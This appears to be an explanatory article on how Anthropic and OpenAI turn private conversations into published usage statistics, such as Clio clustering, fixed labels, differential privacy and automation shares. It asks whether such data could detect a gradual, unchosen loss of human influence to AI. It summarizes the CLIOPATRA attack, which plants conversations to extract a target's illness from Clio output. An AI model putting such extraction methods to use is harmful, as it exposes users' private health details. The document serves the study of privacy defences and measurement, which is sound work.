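# Privacy-preserving usage data as a measure of how much work is delegated to AI

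## The question and the records that might answer it

The AI developer Anthropic publishes statistics on how people use its assistant Claude, and OpenAI does the same for ChatGPT and for Codex, a tool that writes software and does other office work for users. Both companies use automated tools to sort and count private conversations, then release percentages that, if the method works, reveal nothing about any individual. The result is usually called privacy-preserving usage data. Economists mostly want it as evidence about jobs, but it also bears on the broader question of what record would show the change if people gradually handed more work and judgment to AI, with no single event to mark it.

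Ordinary economic statistics would be slow to show that work is being delegated to AI. A lawyer who used to draft contracts might now approve drafts that an AI wrote. The lawyer's job title, employer and salary are the same, so the employment figures don't change. A survey might catch the change if the lawyer had noticed it and answered candidly, but the AI developer has a record of the requests and the drafts. That is a decent reason to look at usage data. Still, even Anthropic expects Claude's effect on the economy to appear in employment and productivity as much as in usage logs, according to the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

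The question matters because of a hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) that humanity could lose its influence over its own institutions without any AI seizing power. The paper argues that the economy, culture and the state stay roughly in line with what people want partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour, for example, has a reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI replaces human work and thought, the paper argues, both people's deliberate control over these systems and the systems' dependence on people weaken. A loss of influence in one system also weakens influence in the others, since economic power shapes politics and culture. The result could be a permanent loss of control that nobody chose. The paper calls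 for detecting and quantifying this process, and suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms of this scenario and of a related one by Kasirzadeh. If anything, the disagreement makes measurement more useful. A sudden takeover would be hard to miss, but a gradual one would look at every stage like people buying convenient software, so both sides need figures over time to support their view. The developers' statistics come from records that their products keep for other reasons, and they include nothing as direct as the share of corporate decisions delegated to AI.

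### What an AI product records

Usage telemetry is the data that an AI product records about its own use. The core records are the raw logs, which contain the text that the user typed and the text that the model wrote back. Telemetry also includes when each message arrived, how many exchanges the conversation had, which model replied, and what kind of account the user has. OpenAI also holds the ages that some users reported and the first names on accounts, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) uses both to compare groups of users.

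How much the logs reveal depends on the form of the product. In a chat, the person reads the model's reply before deciding what to do next. The log records nearly everything the model did, because the model did little except write, but it doesn't record what the person did afterwards. Someone who asks for mortgage advice may follow it, ignore it or show it to a broker, and the log will usually look the same.

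An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools. It can open files, run commands, search the web and change documents. Examples include Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for programming, and Cowork, for office work. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts the short, self-contained exchanges of a chatbot with agents that work on their own for minutes or hours. An agent's log is therefore much longer than a chat's, and much of it is material that no person typed or perhaps even read.

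It also offers more to count. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex by counting turns (a turn is one request plus everything the agent does in response), calls to outside tools, and the number of agents a user had running at once. Two turns counted as simultaneous if they belonged to different threads of work and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. The researchers also measured running time by adding up the time the agent took to respond at each step. They included gaps of up to 30 minutes but excluded longer ones, because those often mean that the agent was waiting for its user. Since several agents can run at once, one person's daily total can exceed 24 hours.

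API traffic comes from other software. An API, or application programming interface, lets a company's program send text to the model and collect the answer, so one engineer can set up a process that makes thousands of requests overnight with nobody watching. The Economic Index first covered business use of the API in its September 2025 edition, and Anthropic describes this traffic as programmatic in its January 2026 report. The model's developer can see the request and the response but not the customer's program around them, and the log usually doesn't record whether a person checks the answer before it takes effect.

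What a count means depends on these differences. Suppose three people each need a summary of customer complaints. One works it out with a chatbot over ten messages. Another gives an agent a single instruction, and the agent reads four hundred emails and writes the summary. The third has a program that sends every complaint to the model through the API as it arrives. If we count the messages people type, the chat user relied on AI the most and the API customer didn't use it at all, which is roughly the reverse of the truth. Johnston and colleagues similarly warn that the standard counts of active users, chats and messages may become less informative as agents spread.

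The line between chat and agent products is also blurry. ChatGPT can browse the web and run code, and some Codex exchanges are plain conversation. Johnston and colleagues report that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool, so nearly 40% of Codex turns used none. They treat tool use as an imperfect sign of agency, since a single web search during a conversation hardly amounts to handing over a job.

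### Counting the work and labelling it

The companies' main alternative to messages is the token, a piece of text that a language model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word. OpenAI treats output tokens, the ones the model generates, as a rough measure of how much work passes through the model. *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI's report on business customers, uses Codex's share of all output tokens as evidence of how far companies have moved towards agents.

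A share of tokens can differ greatly from a share of people. Suppose nine of ten users only chat, and each receives 1,000 tokens of output, while the tenth uses only an agent, which generates 91,000. The agent then accounts for 10% of users and 91% of tokens. Averaging each user's own agent share also gives 10%. Johnston and colleagues use all three kinds of figure, so it is worth checking which one a given percentage is.

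Tokens also have a more basic weakness as a measure of work, because an agent that fails four times before it succeeds generates more of them than one that succeeds the first time. Writing about the Codex study, the trade publication Virtualization Review (2026) pointed out that output tokens are not the same as completed work, better work or economic value. The two companies also don't always count the same thing, so their token figures can't be compared directly. In the June 2026 edition of its Index, Anthropic uses tokens to measure computing cost, and it counts the text Claude processes as well as the text it generates, including internal reasoning.

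Token counts also don't show what the work was. Learning that requires reading the conversations, and another language model does the reading. Here, a classifier is a language model prompted to label each conversation, for example as "work" or "personal". Anthropic (2026) describes producing its basic measures this way, by asking Claude specific questions about the transcripts and turning the answers into statistics.

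The Codex study includes several of its prompts. One has the model choose exactly one of 38 labels for the kind of person who might be making a request, from backend engineer to someone planning a trip, and give no explanation. OpenAI's system then assigns each user the broad type (developer, general knowledge worker or personal user) that came up most often over the previous 30 days. Another prompt has the model estimate how many minutes of hands-on work the request would take an experienced human without AI, leaving out waiting time and the AI's own running time. The resulting number is a model's estimate of how long a hypothetical person would have taken, not a measurement.

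Some telemetry needs no such judgment. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's analysis tool, separates features that software can compute directly, such as the number of turns in a conversation, from features that a model has to extract, such as the conversation's topic. The accuracy of a turn count depends only on the log, while the share of conversations in which people "delegate" also depends on the classifier and the wording of its question. Figures of the second kind come closest to what Kulveit and colleagues want to know.

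Comparing the labels with the rest of the economy also requires a common vocabulary. The companies often use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used it in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* to sort more than four million Claude conversations by task and occupation. Once a classifier has matched a conversation to a task, researchers can look up which occupation typically performs that task and what that occupation pays. OpenAI's Signals data also include a breakdown by O*NET work activity.

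Matching a request to a task does not establish the user's job, though. A shopkeeper's request that Claude check a lease may be matched to a lawyer's task. Anthropic concedes that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. O*NET also catalogues work that people do, so some of the new work that AI creates does not fit it well. For Codex, Johnston and colleagues wrote their own list of task categories, one of which covers configuring Codex.

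### What the companies have published

The main publications, in order:

- December 2024: Anthropic announces its analysis tool in *Clio* (2024); since August 2026 the tool has gone by the name Anthropic Insights.
- February 2025: Anthropic (2025) launches the Economic Index, with the study by Handa and colleagues as its first report.
- September 2025: OpenAI, in *How people are using ChatGPT*, presents "How People Use ChatGPT", a working paper by its economists and David Deming of Harvard on 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts.
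- 2026: OpenAI publishes Signals, a downloadable data set on ChatGPT messages since July 2024; its current version is by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*.
- June 2026: Johnston and colleagues publish the Codex study, which compares individual customers, organizations and OpenAI's own staff.
- June 2026: Anthropic publishes the "Cadences" edition of the Economic Index, which replaces seven-day samples with continuous sampling.
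- August 2026: Anthropic reports on the first outside studies of Claude data in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

### Why the raw logs stay private

None of these publications includes the private conversations behind its figures. There are good reasons why nobody publishes such logs, but without them an outsider who doubts a percentage can't check it by counting again.

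People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' unannounced products. Removing names would not be enough to protect them, because the details can still identify the person. Tamkin and colleagues therefore define private information broadly, to include anything that could point to a small group or a particular organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Even a job title alone can reveal too much. When Johnston and colleagues listed common titles among Codex and ChatGPT users, they hid any title unless it appeared in at least two outside organizations or among OpenAI's own staff. They entirely left out titles that their classifier had marked as unknown or malformed, because the most frequent of these often contained sensitive or identifying information.

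Agent logs make this harder still. An agent that sorts a company's inbox or repairs its customer database may copy some of that data into the log, including details about people who have never used an AI product or agreed to have their data recorded.

Researchers can download and read raw conversations in public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. But these collections don't represent ordinary use well, so they are a poor source for studying whether people gradually hand over judgment to AI at work. Tamkin and colleagues found a large number of requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and an unusual number of conversations in LMSYS in which people were testing what the model could do.

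Even the companies that own the logs use classifiers to analyze them, because millions of messages arrive each day, far more than any team could read. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading them would also be repetitive and sometimes distressing.

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic also note that developers face competitive pressure to keep usage data to themselves, even when releasing it would be in the public interest, because the data could reveal their customer base to rivals. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold a total drawn from a million conversations than to withhold a single conversation. When a developer doesn't publish such a total, outsiders usually can't tell whether the reason is privacy or competition.

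## How private conversations become published percentages

The main difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods of sorting private conversations is that Anthropic's tool can form categories from the conversations themselves, while OpenAI's researchers write the categories beforehand. Anthropic's tool is now called Anthropic Insights, but most research on it still uses its original name, Clio.

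### Clio, step by step

A Clio study starts with a random sample, and the sampling method affects the result. Tamkin and colleagues used two methods. In one, they picked conversations at random, so each had the same chance of selection regardless of length. In the other, they picked Claude's replies at random and kept the conversation each reply came from, which made a conversation with forty replies roughly forty times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. If people delegate bigger jobs in longer conversations, sampling by reply will show more delegation than sampling by conversation, even from the same usage. For their overview of Claude use, the researchers sampled a million conversations by the first method, from about a week in October 2024, all from individual customers on the Free and Pro plans.

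In an invented example, a sample has 1,000 conversations. In one of them, a bakery owner gives her name and town and asks Claude to write to her landlord about a rent increase.

Claude now reads every conversation and answers a set of questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Some facets have a short list of possible answers, and Clio counts those. Others are open-ended, such as what task the user wants done. For these, Claude is told to write at most two sentences and to leave out names, places, phone numbers and other proper nouns. The answer for the bakery owner might be "The task is to draft a letter objecting to a rent increase on business premises." If the model followed its instructions, her name and town are left out. In 2024 this job went to Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, because every conversation has to be read. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a whole run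 at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Clio then groups similar answers. Another model first turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so we can think of each answer as a point in space, with related answers close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k groups. The researchers choose k in advance. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The letter to the landlord would probably end up near a complaint to an insurer and far from a request to repair a web page.

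Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because people who run networks of abusive accounts could otherwise estimate how much traffic they could generate before Clio assigned them their own cluster.

A cluster must also reach a minimum group size, both in conversations and in separate accounts. Anthropic has not published these minimums either, so suppose that they are 50 conversations and 20 accounts. With k set to seven, the sample might look like this:

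| Cluster | Conversations | Accounts | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and repair code | 300 | 240 | Yes |
| Draft letters and emails | 220 | 190 | Yes |
| Explain school and university work | 180 | 150 | Yes |
| Answer health questions | 130 | 120 | Yes |
| Plan trips and meals | 90 | 85 | Yes |
| Write product listings | 60 | 3 | No, too few accounts |
| Rank job applicants | 20 | 18 | No, too few of both |

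The product listings come from only three accounts, so describing that cluster could mean describing three shops. The cluster about job applicants is too small. Clio can drop both, but according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it also merges some clusters that are too small on their own. Together these two have 80 conversations from 21 accounts, which is just enough. The merged cluster might appear as "Help small businesses with routine tasks", and readers would not learn that 18 people had asked an AI to rank job applicants. That group was probably the most interesting in the sample for anyone who wants to know whether people are handing over decisions.

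A larger model then writes a name and a two-sentence description for each remaining cluster. It receives 50 of the short answers from inside the cluster and, for contrast, 50 from just outside it, but none of the conversations.

Finally, Clio has Claude rate each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify an individual, and a 2 means it could identify a particular company, school or community. A 3 might narrow the source to a few thousand people, which Anthropic accepts. If the description of the 220 letters mentioned the tenants of one named housing association, it should get a 2, and Clio would drop the whole cluster. Clio arranges the clusters that pass in a hierarchy, where "Draft letters and emails" might sit under "Writing". For the three outside studies of 2026, Anthropic's staff also read every description before sharing it. They redacted or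 removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, partly because some described ways around Claude's safeguards.

These protections apply to research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also describes a separate version of Clio for safety work, which omits the minimum group sizes and the privacy rating and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results back to individual accounts. Because Anthropic is able to look more closely, the anonymity of the published figures depends on its decisions about what to release and to whom.

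### OpenAI's fixed labels and clean room

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) picked one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They excluded users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed identifying details from the messages. Classifiers, most running on the small model GPT-5 mini, then labeled each message using lists the researchers had written in advance. These lists ranged from two labels, for whether a message was for work, to 333, for work activities.

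A single message can be meaningless by itself, so the classifiers also take up to ten earlier messages as input. In the paper's example, a user who has just asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers writes only "10 more".

Under this system, the bakery owner's request would count as work and as writing. Because OpenAI keeps labels from a fixed list instead of free-form descriptions, they can't reveal her name. But a fixed list misses any category that no one thought to include. If it has no label for ranking job applicants, those requests are counted under a broader one. Clio could have grouped those requests without anyone looking for them, but it would then have withheld the group for being too small.

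Fixed labels are also better for following a trend. Anthropic warns that two Clio runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that randomness in the model's wording can change cluster sizes. If a cluster about hiring grew from 2% to 3% of conversations between two reports, some or all of the growth might come from that randomness. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for showing what each category contains. It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, though Clio puts each conversation in a single cluster.

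Chatterji and colleagues also wanted to compare people in different occupations, but ChatGPT's records alone were not enough for this. They used a data clean room, which lets two parties run calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A vendor supplied information from public sources on the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. The researchers needed approval from a committee of six co-authors, and then from the data partner, before running any query on this information. The partner approved only code that reported on groups of at least 100 users. If the data included 99 anesthesiologists, the output would have to hide them or count them in a wider category such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted the employment data when the study ended, which helps protect privacy but prevents anyone from rerunning the analysis on the same records.

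### Tests of the privacy claim

Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, provided the first evidence that it protects people's privacy. They applied the automated privacy rating to 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After Claude reduced each conversation to a short answer, the figure fell to about 1.5%. No final cluster description scored below 4.

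The reliability of these numbers depends on the accuracy of the rating. When the team tested it on 1,237 examples, it correctly separated private from acceptable text 98% of the time. But the team had made the private examples by inserting invented personal details into harmless descriptions. A model that spots an inserted name or address may still miss a description that identifies someone through a combination of ordinary facts.

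In 2026 Anthropic brought in outsiders. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the clusters that it was about to publish from the three outside studies, and two weeks to identify users from them. The lab also received Anthropic's privacy threat model, a document that sets out which harms the system must prevent and what sort of attacker it must withstand. The attacker resembles the "motivated intruder" of British data-protection guidance, a competent person who will use any public source, and Anthropic adds access to the most capable AI models. It gave the lab $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more. Anthropic lists four harms:

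- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about a small group, such as one local congregation
- exposing an organization's private plans.

The lab reidentified no one and found no breach of the threat model. However, it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description still contained some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since the link doesn't reveal who used the software, but the company plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies.

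Anthropic also accepts that readers can sometimes recover a withheld number by subtraction. Suppose a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium frustration. The remaining conversation must belong to the suppressed "high" group. The company treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes above.

The audit is decent evidence that a skilled outsider can't identify people from that release. But it tested only attackers who work from what Anthropic publishes, and an attacker might also try to influence what goes into the data.

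Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied that possibility in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They used a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and filled it with conversations from the public WildChat collection and invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add their own conversations to the data. From Clio's output, the attacker recovered the target's illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when giving an answer. Guessing from the known facts alone succeeded 22% of the time.

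The 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of openly available models, with about 1,000 conversations. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the figure was 17%. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it was 2%, even though the attacker then knew five symptoms. Anthropic's real studies use about 250,000 conversations or more, so the success rate against them would probably be lower still. However, in the test with the 2% success rate, every illness the attacker named was correct.

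The result for Clio's automated privacy rating was worse. Annamalai and colleagues left that step out of their main experiments and tested it separately, on 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted an illness. The rating flagged none of them and gave a perfect 5 to more than half. The reason given was that an age, a gender and a common disease are not identifying details, which is true of each one separately. But someone who already knows most of those facts about a neighbour can learn the remaining one from the description.

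Anthropic argues in its threat model that planting conversations in this way is impractical. It reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to act or which question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample of an enormous volume of traffic, gather in one cluster, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what the attacker would gain.

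Annamalai and colleagues answer that if outsiders can design studies, the attacker could be a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows a study's design in advance. Anthropic's threat model covers a stranger who plants conversations and a malicious researcher who writes harmful questions, but not one person who does both. Annamalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse for the claim that malicious actors already send Claude huge numbers of conversations. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

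Anthropic is probably right that the danger to an ordinary user is currently small. But its argument depends on how much effort extraction takes, and automated accounts keep getting cheaper to run, so Clio's protection could weaken even if Clio stays the same. Annamalai and colleagues think the fixed labels in OpenAI's method make this sort of extraction unlikely. They suspect that rare labels could still single people out, but they did not test this.

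### Differential privacy and URANIA

There is a form of protection that doesn't depend on a model following instructions or on an attacker's lack of patience. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result. A method achieves this by adding random noise, so that the same data can produce slightly different results on different runs. Take two data sets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. A method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set E of possible results:

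Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero. The important number is ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.04, so including the bakery owner's conversation can make any given result at most about 4% more likely. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the guarantee is very weak.

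For a simple count, the average size of the noise is about 1/ε, so at an ε of 0.1 the published number would typically be off by about 10 conversations. That is under 5% of the 220 letters and emails in the invented sample, but half of the 20 conversations about job applicants. The average size of the noise is the same for every cluster, so it distorts small counts proportionally more.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Clio-like tool built at Google that provides this guarantee. The tool adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and again when it measures their sizes, and it skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200. The tool adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description using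 only the most frequent keywords. Because this second model never receives the conversations or summaries of them, it can't be tricked into repeating private details from them.

URANIA's privacy protection removes a lot of detail. The researchers ran URANIA on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection and checked what share of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in URANIA's descriptions. The share was 91% with the noise switched off and 72% with the weakest protection they tested (an ε of 10 for the clustering and 5 for the keywords). It fell to 46% and then 27% as they strengthened the protection, and to 8% at the strongest setting (2 and 1). The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 under the weakest protection to 300 under the strongest.

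A language model that compared pairs of descriptions chose URANIA's in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because they were more focused. But when it scored the descriptions separately, both tools averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

URANIA weakens the CLIOPATRA attack. Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA at an ε of 25, far looser than normally recommended, and the attacker's answers were correct only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. At an ε of 50, URANIA gave no protection with one of the four model families. Peter Kairouz of Google Research co-wrote both the URANIA and CLIOPATRA papers, and Google competes with Anthropic, although the experiments can be judged on their own merits.

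Google has since used URANIA on real customers' data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini, Google's assistant. All their published statistics together used an ε of at most 0.04. They still obtained roughly 800 clusters after dropping every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, which is much better than the earlier test would suggest. This is probably partly because they sampled at random from a far larger volume of traffic, so an observer can't be sure that a given conversation was in the study. However, the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how requests were worded across categories, such as comparisons of word and adjective counts.

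The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is much weaker for someone who discusses an illness in fifty conversations that are all in the sample. The conversations' privacy budgets add up to 2 (fifty times 0.04), which raises the factor from 1.04 to about 7. Liu and colleagues describe a guarantee for all of a user's conversations as an open research problem.

### What privacy costs the measurement

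Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when it is very consequential. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for gradual change, because new practices are rare at first. Suppose that the job-applicant requests in the invented sample doubled every quarter, from 20 to 40 to 80. With a minimum of 50 conversations, the category would go unpublished for two quarters and then appear at 8%, so steady growth would look like a sudden arrival. A larger sample helps, since 20 in 1,000 becomes 20,000 in a million, but rarer uses would still be hidden until they reached the minimum.

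Raising the minimum has the opposite effect. When Anthropic does this, as it plans to, some small clusters may disappear from its releases even though people's use of Claude hasn't changed. A reader who missed the change of method could easily mistake this for a decline in use.

Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. Its researchers address this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers tested theirs on WildChat, where they could compare each answer with the text, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question in the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had distorted them. Staff noticed that problem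 in the descriptions, but a wrong label that seemed plausible would be much harder to notice.

Privacy conflicts most directly with following the same people over time. Anthropic argues that nobody can identify people by combining its studies, because each study uses a fresh random sample from its own period. It says it would have to revisit this if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows use over time. A series of facts identifies a person far more easily than a single fact does. A cluster about rent disputes in March reveals nothing about the bakery owner, but a record that one account disputed a rent increase in March, asked about bankruptcy in June and applied for jobs in September might fit nobody else. With differential privacy, the guarantee for each conversation can stay as strong as new conversations are added each month, but the protection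 weakens for a person who appears month after month.

A company can compare one sample with the next without following the same people. Suppose users hand over a whole task in 30% of conversations one year and 40% the next. Existing users may be delegating more, which would be some evidence that people are gradually giving up work they used to do themselves. Or the product may have attracted new users who delegate a lot, which might only mean that more people have started using AI.

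Chatterji and colleagues partly get around this by tracking everyone who signed up for ChatGPT in the same quarter as a group. This let them show that the share of work-related messages fell mainly because of changes within each group, not because new users arrived. The groups are large enough that nobody in them stands out, so the averages can't show whether a shopkeeper who has an AI draft her letters this year will let it decide next year whether to accept her landlord's offer.

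## What counts as delegating work to AI

People delegate work to AI when they give it a task and are less involved than if they did it alone or jointly with the AI. No company measures this directly, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish seven proxy measures. These capture different things, such as how much the user and the AI went back and forth, how many choices the AI made, or how long it worked. The same piece of work can therefore count as full delegation on one measure and as none on another.

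### Anthropic's five interaction patterns

Since its first Economic Index report, Anthropic has sorted conversations by how the user works with Claude. The prompt that Handa and colleagues published has Claude choose among five patterns:

- Directive: "Human delegates complete task execution to AI with minimal interaction". Someone asks Claude to format a document and leaves it at that.
- Feedback loop: the two go back and forth, with the "human mainly providing feedback from the environment". A typical user pastes in an error message, tries Claude's fix, and returns with the next error.
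- Task iteration: the two also go back and forth, but with "the human refining the AI outputs". The user likes a draft marketing strategy but wants it to include concrete metrics.
- Learning: the user wants something explained, and isn't mainly asking Claude to get a job done.
- Validation: "Human uses AI to check or validate their own work".

If a conversation contains several patterns, Claude picks the one that appears most often. If it can't tell, it answers "None", and the prompt encourages it to do so "liberally". Anthropic then adds the patterns up:

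automation share = (directive + feedback loop) ÷ all conversations

augmentation share = (task iteration + learning + validation) ÷ all conversations

According to Anthropic, 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were automation and 52% were augmentation. The other 3% fitted none of the patterns.

The automation share depends on whether the total includes conversations without a label. Handa and colleagues reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation, which add up to 100%, so they evidently left those conversations out. Anthropic's January 2026 report gives 41% and 56% for the start of the series. Comparing the original 43% with the later 45% therefore shows a rise of two percentage points instead of the four in the consistent series.

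The two groups follow a distinction that economists draw between technology that replaces human labour and technology that makes people better at their work. This makes the shares useful to researchers outside Anthropic, who can also apply them to single tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, label each task by whichever share is larger. For preparing and grading tests, 58.1% of conversations were directive and 3.9% were feedback loops, so the task counts as automated, with an automation share of about 62%. Another task counts as augmented because its augmentation share was 48.2% and its automation share was 47.9%, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points.

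The most debatable choice is to count feedback loops as automation. The reasoning seems to be that a user who only relays error messages contributes little judgment. That fitted the early data well, since Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority of feedback loops involved coding and debugging. But Anthropic's descriptions have since become looser. In September 2025, it described these users as people who "automate tasks and provide feedback to Claude as needed". In June 2026, it gave the example of someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the original prompt, that counts as task iteration, a form of augmentation, because the user is refining the AI's output. Perhaps only the description changed and the classifier still works as before, but a reader can't tell from the example whether such a conversation is counted as automation or augmentation.

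The measured share of delegated work depends heavily on which interactions count as automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses Anthropic's data on 3,364 task-level patterns and reports that 78.7% of interactions are augmentation and 21.3% are automation. It counts feedback loops, 32.5% of the total, as augmentation and describes them as people refining AI outputs, which is how Anthropic's prompt defines task iteration. Anthropic classifies feedback loops as automation, and doing the same here raises automation to 53.8%, a majority of interactions.

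The automation share can also rise when nobody wants to delegate more. When directive conversations became more common during 2025, Anthropic suggested that people might have grown more confident about handing over complete tasks. But Anthropic also noted that users might be achieving more of their goals in a single exchange, simply because the models had improved. Suppose a manager wants a two-page summary and will accept nothing less than a good one. An older model needs three rounds of correction, so the conversation counts as task iteration. A newer model gets it right immediately, so the conversation counts as directive. The manager wanted the same thing both times and was just as demanding, yet the conversation has moved from augmentation to automation. (A programmer whose bug now takes one attempt to fix moves from feedback loop to directive, which leaves the automation share unchanged.)

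The data can also overstate delegation. Handa and colleagues warn that users may edit Claude's answers outside the chat, so the true share of augmentation could be higher than the published one. For example, if someone requests a speech in one message and then spends the evening rewriting it, the conversation still counts as directive.

Anthropic receives API requests with nothing to link them to earlier exchanges, so it analyzes each request and its answer separately. A person who refines a text five times through another company's app may therefore look like five customers who each made one request. Anthropic classed about three quarters of API traffic as automation in November 2025. Much of that traffic surely is automated, but this method would make some of it look automated even if it weren't.

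### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI's researchers classify what the user wants as asking, doing or expressing. In Chatterji and colleagues' prompt, asking means "seeking information or advice" that will leave the user better informed or help them "make better decisions". Doing covers "requests for output that is created primarily by the model", such as an email, a project timeline or a piece of code. Expressing covers anything in which the user requests neither information nor a task, such as a greeting or a complaint about the weather.

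Doing is the closest of the three to delegation. Chatterji and colleagues explain that doing produces output the user can use directly in their work, while asking supports a decision without producing any output. In their example, a user with a sports injury who wants advice on how to recover is asking, and one who wants a recovery plan to print out is doing, although the two answers might contain much the same information.

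The labels are simple enough that most readers could apply them to their own messages and agree with the classifier. They also distinguish consulting an AI from having it produce something. Anthropic's patterns do this less clearly because augmentation includes both explanations and jointly written documents.

But the labels apply to single messages and don't show how involved the user was. "Write the annual report" is labeled "doing", and so is the thirteenth small correction to a report that the user has steered from the first line. The label also covers requests to rework something the user wrote. About two thirds of the writing messages in the ChatGPT study asked for changes to the user's own text, such as edits or translations, and few people would call it delegation to have a finished letter made more formal.

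### The AI autonomy score

In January 2026, Anthropic added a measure of how far users delegate decision-making to Claude. A classifier rates each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). This measure differs from Anthropic's automation share. In Anthropic's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because it is directive, but it should get a low autonomy score because it leaves Claude little to decide.

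In the June 2026 edition, calculations, translations and answers to factual questions have the lowest scores. Apps, websites, games and presentations have the highest, because the request leaves many results possible and Claude has to choose one. This measure is more relevant than a count of exchanges to the concern that people are gradually handing over judgment.

Measuring the AI's autonomy can also give the opposite answer from the automation share about which users delegate more. In November 2025, API traffic was twice as likely to be directive as conversations on Claude.ai (64% against 32%), yet Anthropic found that Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. Businesses were apparently sending Claude many narrow, well-specified jobs, while people in the chat app stayed involved but left more of the task unspecified.

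The score's main weakness is that it reflects how many choices Claude makes, not how much they matter. Anthropic reports that the average conversation scored 3.4. Requests to develop and debug software and requests about managing one's personal life both scored 3.5, although Claude estimated that the software jobs would take a person 3.3 hours and the personal ones 1.8. Writing a child's birthday quiz, which involves dozens of small choices about questions, order and tone, could easily score higher than deciding whether to sign a lease, which involves one.

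### The size of the job and the amount of AI work

Both companies also estimate how long a job would take a skilled person without AI. Anthropic makes this estimate for whole conversations, and its average in November 2025 was 3.1 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for the person and Claude together. For Codex, Johnston and colleagues estimate the time for individual requests, then report the share of users who made at least one request above a given length, such as one hour or eight hours, in a month. A user who makes one such request in a month counts the same as a user who makes one every day.

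These estimates add the sense of scale that the labels lack, and they are at least roughly informative. Johnston and colleagues tested theirs on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The model's estimates were generally longer than those times, but typical workers would also take longer than the fastest contestants.

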